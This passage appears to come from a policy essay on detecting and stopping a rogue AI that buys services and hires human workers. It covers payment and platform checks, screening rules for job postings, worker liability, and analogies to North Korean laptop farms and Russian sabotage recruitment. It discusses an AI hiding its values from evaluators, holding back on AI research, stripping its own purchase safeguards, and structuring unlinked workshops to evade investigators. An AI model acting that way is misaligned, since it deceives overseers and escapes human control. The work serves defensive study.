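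There is no sign yet of the plateau that Salib predicted, and scores on the Remote Labor Index have risen quickly. But this doesn't refute him. AIs may not yet be able to improve themselves without help, as the rejected papers suggest. His prediction also applies only if AIs have a say in whether to build the next model, and at Anthropic and OpenAI people make that decision. Salib warned that humans could push AI past the human level without any AI choosing to improve itself, and he said in 2024 that the leading companies were deliberately building systems to help with AI research. His prediction is therefore hard to test while people make these decisions.

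The same reports are also weak evidence against his view of what an AI would choose. An employee who trains their own replacement at the boss's request has shown that they can do it, but might never have chosen to. Claude writes code for future models because Anthropic assigns that work, and developers train their models to do what users ask. If a model regularly refused, its developers would probably train it further until it stopped. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the more general point that training rewards an AI for doing what its trainers want, while its reasons for doing so remain largely unknown.

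Asking the model doesn't settle the question either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a test question in which an AI designs its successor. It can follow the official specification, or secretly pass on its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. An AI that intended to pass on its own values would have good reason to choose the official specification on a test.

Better evidence could come from comparing how well models do different kinds of work. If a model did unusually badly at AI research compared with other programming of similar difficulty, it might be holding back, or it might just lack the skill. The most direct evidence would come from an AI that controlled its own weights, had plenty of money and took instructions from nobody, but such an AI would already be rogue.

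## Noticing and stopping a rogue AI's purchases

Most computer security aims to prevent damage or repair it. A company can close the weak points that intruders use, and it can restore files lost in an attack from a backup. Neither measure helps against a rogue AI that rents a workshop and pays on time, because the AI hasn't broken in and the landlord has lost nothing.

Software that detects attacks has the same weakness. Mehta and Deshkumar explain that standard web defenses would have missed the abuse they found on RentAHuman because the requests came from customers with valid accounts. Only the text of a posting showed what the customer wanted, and for many jobs even the text would look harmless. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* notes that a contractor who photographs a building triggers no alert, and a freelancer who registers a company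 passes background checks because the work is legal.

An AI that buys things depends on sellers who can refuse, unlike an AI that runs on hacked machines. Its payments usually leave a record, and there is often a witness. Refusing a customer also does far less harm to bystanders than a drastic measure such as shutting down part of the internet.

Sellers can also cut off any ongoing service the AI pays for, such as a server, but they cannot undo a delivery that a courier has already made or take back advice that the AI has saved.

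### Six places to intervene

| Place | What it can reveal | Cost to honest users | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Clients and finished work, or victims if the AI steals | Identity checks on freelancers and small sellers | Freelance sites, tax offices, cybercrime police |
| Payments | Amounts, dates and the holders of both accounts | Delays, wrongly frozen accounts, exclusion of people without papers | Banks, payment companies, financial-crime agencies |
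| Labor platforms | Job descriptions, messages and a customer's other postings | Slower hiring and less privacy | The platforms |
| Infrastructure | Bills and usage, but usually not the content | Loss of anonymous services, which journalists and dissidents also use | Cloud, hosting and phone companies |
| Company registries | Directors, addresses and sometimes owners | Fees, paperwork and personal details on public record | Registrars and lawmakers |
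| Workers | Instructions, premises, equipment and habits | Suspicion of ordinary employers | The workers, and then the police |

How a rogue AI earns its money greatly affects how easily it is noticed. An answer in the online discussion *Who is responsible for shutting down rogue AI?* says that cybercrime units must be part of the solution, but that a rogue AI would be much harder to detect if it earned its money legitimately, for example by freelancing. Satisfied clients, unlike theft victims, have no reason to complain to the police. The police also need legal grounds to act. In most places, no law forbids a company from following an AI's instructions, so investigators who identified such a company might have to look for another offense, such as a false statement to a bank.

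Payments are the most useful place to intervene, because nearly every purchase depends on them. Banks in many countries must already report suspicious transactions. In the United States, banks and other financial firms filed about 4.6 million such reports in fiscal year 2023, far more than investigators could follow up one by one.

A check that rarely makes mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms if rogue AIs are rare. Suppose a payment company has 10 million customers, of whom 100 secretly act for a rogue AI. Its check flags 90% of those 100 and 0.1% of honest customers. The company will flag 90 accounts that belong to the AI's helpers and about 10,000 that belong to honest customers. If it froze all of them, fewer than 1 in 100 would belong to the helpers.

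A second check would help a lot if it used different information. Suppose a labor platform examined the flagged accounts with the same accuracy, using job descriptions instead of payments. About 81 correctly flagged accounts would remain, along with only about 10 honest ones. But the bank and the platform would have to share customer data, which privacy law often restricts. Each could also reasonably assume that catching rogue AIs is somebody else's job.

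Infrastructure sellers can act fastest, but they may not know whom they are serving. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. If a paid helper opened an account for an AI, this check would identify the helper but not the AI.

Company registries see the least of what a company does after it has registered. Since March 2024, Britain's registry has been able to question and reject suspicious filings, which helps against invented names and addresses but less against a real person who registers a company on the AI's behalf. Most American companies no longer have to name their owners to the federal government.

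Long-term employees see the most. But if one told the police only that their boss might be an AI, the report would probably get little attention, because having an AI for a boss is not a crime. A government that wanted such reports would have to give people somewhere to send them and train staff to assess them.

### Seven rules for screening job postings

Labor platforms can screen every job description before workers see it. To test how well this could work, Mehta and Deshkumar wrote seven simple rules and applied them to the 303 postings they had collected from RentAHuman. The rules cover signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact or payment outside the platform, and large numbers of openings at a low price. They flagged 52 postings, 51 of which Mehta and Deshkumar had already judged abusive and one harmless. RentAHuman appeared to do no such screening at the time.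 Postings that openly asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords stayed up for as long as the customers wanted.

The result probably makes the rules look better than they are, because Mehta and Deshkumar wrote them after labeling the postings and then tested them on the same postings. They argue that this order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it let the labels influence the rules. They also went back to two borderline postings that the rules had flagged and decided that both were abusive after all. A fairer test would use postings they had not yet seen. They report that the rules caught every posting labeled as abusive, but it is unclear how, since no rule obviously fits the request for a soft drink in Barcelona.

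The rules mostly caught careless fraud. Of the 51 abusive postings, 34 matched the rule about many places at a low price. An AI that hired one courier at the usual rate would not match it. Mehta and Deshkumar warn that a sophisticated customer could get past the rules, which they offer as a minimum rather than a complete defense. A rogue AI would probably write more carefully than most customers in their sample, and many of its jobs might contain nothing suspicious.

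The paper also proposes limits on how quickly one account can post, accurate labels on jobs posted by programs, and human approval for risky jobs. One employee could have handled approval on RentAHuman by reading every posting, since the site received only about 10 to 15 new ones a day after its launch week. On a large freelance site, the same policy would need a sizable staff and delay many honest customers.

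They also propose putting the check inside the AI agent's own software, which would refuse to buy in risky categories unless a person approved. This could stop an ordinary agent that had misunderstood its user, but a rogue AI that controlled its own software could remove the check.

### Workers who do not know the purpose

The law can encourage workers to ask questions by making them responsible for what they help to do, but English law protects those who honestly didn't know. Someone who carries out the physical part of a crime without knowing the relevant facts is called an innocent agent, and the law treats whoever used that person as the criminal. Krook cites an old case, *Saunders & Archer*, in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she passed it to their child, who died. The husband was guilty of murder and the wife was not.

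A courier who unknowingly delivered something for a rogue AI would be in much the same position as the wife who unknowingly passed on the poisoned apple. A person is guilty of assisting a crime only if they know the essential facts that make it a crime. Krook adds that workers who suspect a crime and deliberately avoid asking may count as knowing. Unlike the poisoner, the AI could not be convicted, because it is not a legal person.

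Krook examines five scenarios, including one where an AI breaks the law on its own initiative, one where a user orders a crime and one where nobody can identify the user. In each, he considers whether the user, the AI, its developer and the hired worker are liable, which makes 20 outcomes. He finds clear liability in one, for the user who deliberately orders a crime. In ten, liability depends on what the person knew, intended or neglected, and in nine the party is not liable.

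The tally overstates how often a crime would go unpunished, because five of the nine outcomes without liability are for the AI itself. The worker's liability depends in every scenario on what the worker knew. The tally also counts each scenario once, however likely it is. But a rogue AI has no user, so the one party Krook found clearly liable would be missing. He notes that when nobody can identify the user, the worker may be the only person the police can find, which would give them a strong reason to hold the worker responsible.

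His proposed reforms apply to three groups:

- **Users** could commit an offense by deliberately bypassing an AI's safety measures. A law modeled on Britain's Animals Act could also make them responsible for a dangerous AI that escapes their control, as the keeper of a dangerous animal is.
- **Developers** could be liable for large-scale harm without proof of intent or carelessness, as chemical manufacturers can be for pollution. Courts could also infer a company's recklessness from its policies and procedures, an approach he takes from Australian law.
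- **Workers** could have a duty to take reasonable care when they deal with AI agents. Somebody whom an agent asked to accept a huge money transfer, for instance, would have to find out more before agreeing.

He rejects punishing AIs, partly because a copy could carry on under a new account. The rules for users and developers could make an escape less likely but would do little to stop an AI that had already escaped. Only the duty on workers would directly affect such an AI's purchases, by making some people refuse the work and others ask questions.

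Krook also suggests strict liability for workers where the risk is common knowledge, so they could be guilty without having known or intended anything wrong. This could easily discourage reporting. A courier who discovered the purpose of a delivery a week later would have good reason to keep quiet, because telling the police would mean confessing to a crime. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting workers who report promptly. The duty of reasonable care is the better proposal because it requires workers to notice only what an ordinary person would.

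### North Korea's remote workers and their helpers

North Korea is the best-documented example of a hidden party paying ordinary people for a presence it couldn't have in its own name. Its government places IT workers in remote jobs at American companies under stolen or borrowed identities. The companies send each worker a laptop, believing the worker lives in the United States. A paid American helper receives the laptop and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad. Investigators call a home with many such laptops a laptop farm.

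A helper can work for years at low cost. Help Net Security's *Helping North Korean IT remote workers is becoming a fast track to prison* (2026) describes two helpers who each received an 18-month sentence. One of them, Erick Ntekereze Prince of New York, helped at least three workers between June 2020 and August 2024, and American companies paid more than $943,000 in salaries through his scheme. ITPro's *Two US nationals sentenced for role in prolific fake worker laptop farms* reports that Prince's company supplied the workers as "certified" staff and that the workers paid him $89,000, about 9% of the salaries.

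The other helper, Matthew Isaac Knoot of Nashville, ran his laptop farm for about 13 months. At least four companies paid more than $250,000 to the workers behind it, and then spent more than $500,000 inspecting and repairing their systems.

Lyngaas (2026), in *Two Americans sentenced to prison for North Korean tech worker scheme*, reports on a larger scheme that earned $5 million using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. Two New Jersey men set up front companies to make the North Korean workers look like legitimate American employees. One was sentenced to nine years in prison and the other to more than seven.

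Lyngaas also quotes Michael Barnhart, a security researcher, as saying that staffing agencies unknowingly vouch for such workers and claim to have checked their backgrounds. An employer who trusts the agency may then not check again. A rogue AI could benefit in the same way if one seller accepted its company and later sellers relied on that judgment.

According to ITPro, the security company KnowBe4 unknowingly hired one of the workers, and its security staff noticed when the new hire began loading malicious software as soon as the laptop arrived. Prince's workers, by contrast, drew salaries for up to four years. Two cases are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the idea that damage is easier to detect than ordinary work.

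But even people who do their jobs quietly leave records. Companies reported most of the wages from Knoot's scheme to the tax authorities under the names of the Americans whose identities the workers had stolen. Any of those Americans could have noticed income reported by an employer they had never heard of. Other possible clues are many laptops at one address and wages sent abroad soon after they are paid.

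American authorities have recently acted against the homes that house laptop farms, the people who help run them and the money they bring in. By May 2026, prosecutors had convicted eight laptop farm operators in five months. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that agents raided more than 40 homes in Texas during one week in September and seized 187 laptops and other devices. Prosecutors have also charged two Americans with helping North Koreans earn more than $3 million from about 70 companies.

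In October, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on two Russians, accusing each of laundering about $3.5 million in digital money for North Korean companies (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Russians, North Koreans for laundering IT worker earnings*). Sanctions can make legitimate exchanges and banks refuse to deal with such people, even when no court can reach them.

These actions may have only a temporary effect. iTnews' *US raids 40 laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* says that researchers expect the disruption from the raids to be short. If the helper who receives their laptops goes to prison, the workers abroad can look for another. A rogue AI that kept its money and its copies might recover in the same way.

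A rogue AI would lack North Korea's territory, where American police can't arrest its workers, and its loyal officials, who can supervise them in person. One of the North Koreans under the new sanctions led a group of IT workers in Russia, and his job was to monitor them and make sure they met their earnings targets. But a rogue AI might not need separate workers to earn money, since it could do the remote jobs itself.

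### People recruited online for sabotage in Europe

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments have accused Russian intelligence services of hiring strangers through messaging apps to set fires and damage property. The recruits are often young, short of money and untrained in espionage, and some do not know or care who is paying them. They resemble a rogue AI's hired workers more closely than the laptop farmers do, because they do physical jobs for someone they have never met.

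The work can begin with small tasks. In December 2023, a Polish court convicted 14 people of belonging to a spy ring that had recruited members online. Some first put up leaflets, then placed cameras along railways that carried aid to Ukraine. The ring also prepared to derail trains, but police arrested its members before it could do so.

A remote customer may be able to buy a physical act without being able to control its timing. Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old Englishman, agreed over Telegram to arrange an arson at a London warehouse for a contact connected with Russia's Wagner Group. The people he recruited set the fire in March 2024, causing about £1 million of damage to a business that sent aid to Ukraine. His contact then complained that he had acted too early and without approval, and said he would get less money or none.

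Police found extensive messages on Earl's phone. In 2025, a court sentenced him to 17 years in prison and jailed four of the others. The customer was in another country, out of reach. Lithuania also imprisoned a teenager who had set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius after being promised €10,000 and a used BMW.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 34 Russian attacks in Europe in 2024, up from 12 the year before. Not all of the attacks involved people recruited online. The number rose even though some recruited saboteurs failed and others went to prison after succeeding. A customer who treats workers as disposable may not mind losing them after one job.

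Most of these crimes came to light because people notice fires. Investigators could start from the scene and work back through camera footage, phone records and payments. Ordinary errands run for a rogue AI would leave no such scene to start from. If the AI hired people for an attack, the police would probably catch some of them soon afterward, but might take much longer to realize that an AI had hired them.

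### What the known cases leave out

Court records make hidden employers look easier to catch than they are, because the records cover only schemes that investigators discovered. Suppose 100 schemes begin on the same day, investigators find 30 of them within two years, and the other 70 continue. Court records will describe only those 30, so someone relying on them would conclude that every scheme fails within two years.

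The schemes that investigators find may also be the careless ones. A helper who keeps dozens of laptops at home is more likely to attract attention than one who keeps two. The Texas raids covered more than 40 homes in one week, which suggests that discovery is far from complete, but nobody outside the government knows how many schemes investigators missed.

The same problem affects any estimate for rogue AIs. There is no confirmed public case of a rogue AI secretly employing people. This could mean that none has done it, or that any that did avoided detection. Current models often make mistakes as managers, which is a reason to favor the first explanation, but a weaker one as models improve.

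### Does growth make a rogue AI easier to stop?

A rogue AI with one helper and a small server might escape notice for years. People disagree about what would happen if it grew. Segerie (2024) argues in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that an AI able to earn more than its computing costs could spread like a virus that never quite disappears, since it could spread again from any one place where it survived. He gives a 60% chance that an AI able to copy itself, adapt, hide and resist shutdown would start an irreversible, gradual loss of human control, but thinks early versions might be stupid enough that people could stop them.

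A commenter on Segerie's post takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that an AI of roughly human ability would have to live at the edges of society and constantly evade attempts to find it. If it began to spend large amounts of money, it would also have to fool the police and withstand public scrutiny. The commenter accepts that a superintelligence could do all this. Segerie replies, in part, that he doubts governments would respond competently.

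The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a large operation can be easy to notice but very hard to shut down completely. Suppose a rogue AI runs 20 small workshops, each under a separate company, and investigators have a 30% chance of finding any one of them in a given year, regardless of what happens to the others. That year, they will almost certainly find at least one, but on average they will find only six, and the chance that they find all 20 is practically zero.

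This changes if one discovery leads to the next. A bank account might connect two workshops, or an employee might have worked at both. If each workshop that investigators find leads them to an average of *r* others, the expected number they find from one starting point in a large network is

1 / (1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is below 1. At *r* = 0.5, one discovery exposes two workshops in total, and at *r* = 0.9 it exposes ten. If *r* is 1 or more, one discovery could bring down most of the network.

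An AI could keep *r* low by running workshops that share nothing, but it would then lose much of the benefit of being large. Twenty isolated groups of five people can only do small jobs, not the kind of project that needs a group of 100 with many specialists and a lot of equipment. Each workshop also needs its own tools, accounts and legal papers. North Korea's laptop farms can stay separate because they all do the same simple job. A project with many connected parts would require moving people and materials between sites, which would give investigators more to trace.

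Investigators also don't have to close everything to make a difference. In the long run, the number of workshops in operation is

workshops opened per month × average lifetime in months

If the AI opens two workshops a month and each lasts ten months, it will eventually have 20 running at once. If investigators cut the average lifetime to five months, it will have ten, and it will spend a larger share of its money on replacing them. That would be a good result against an AI that needed a large organization to reach its goal, but not against one whose goal was only to survive or that needed only one workshop to do something terrible.

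Copies of one AI would probably share many habits, unlike the managers of a human network. They might write job advertisements in the same style, choose similar suppliers and make the same odd mistakes in every city. An investigator who had read one workshop's messages might then recognize another workshop run by the same AI, even if the two had never shared an employee or a bank account.
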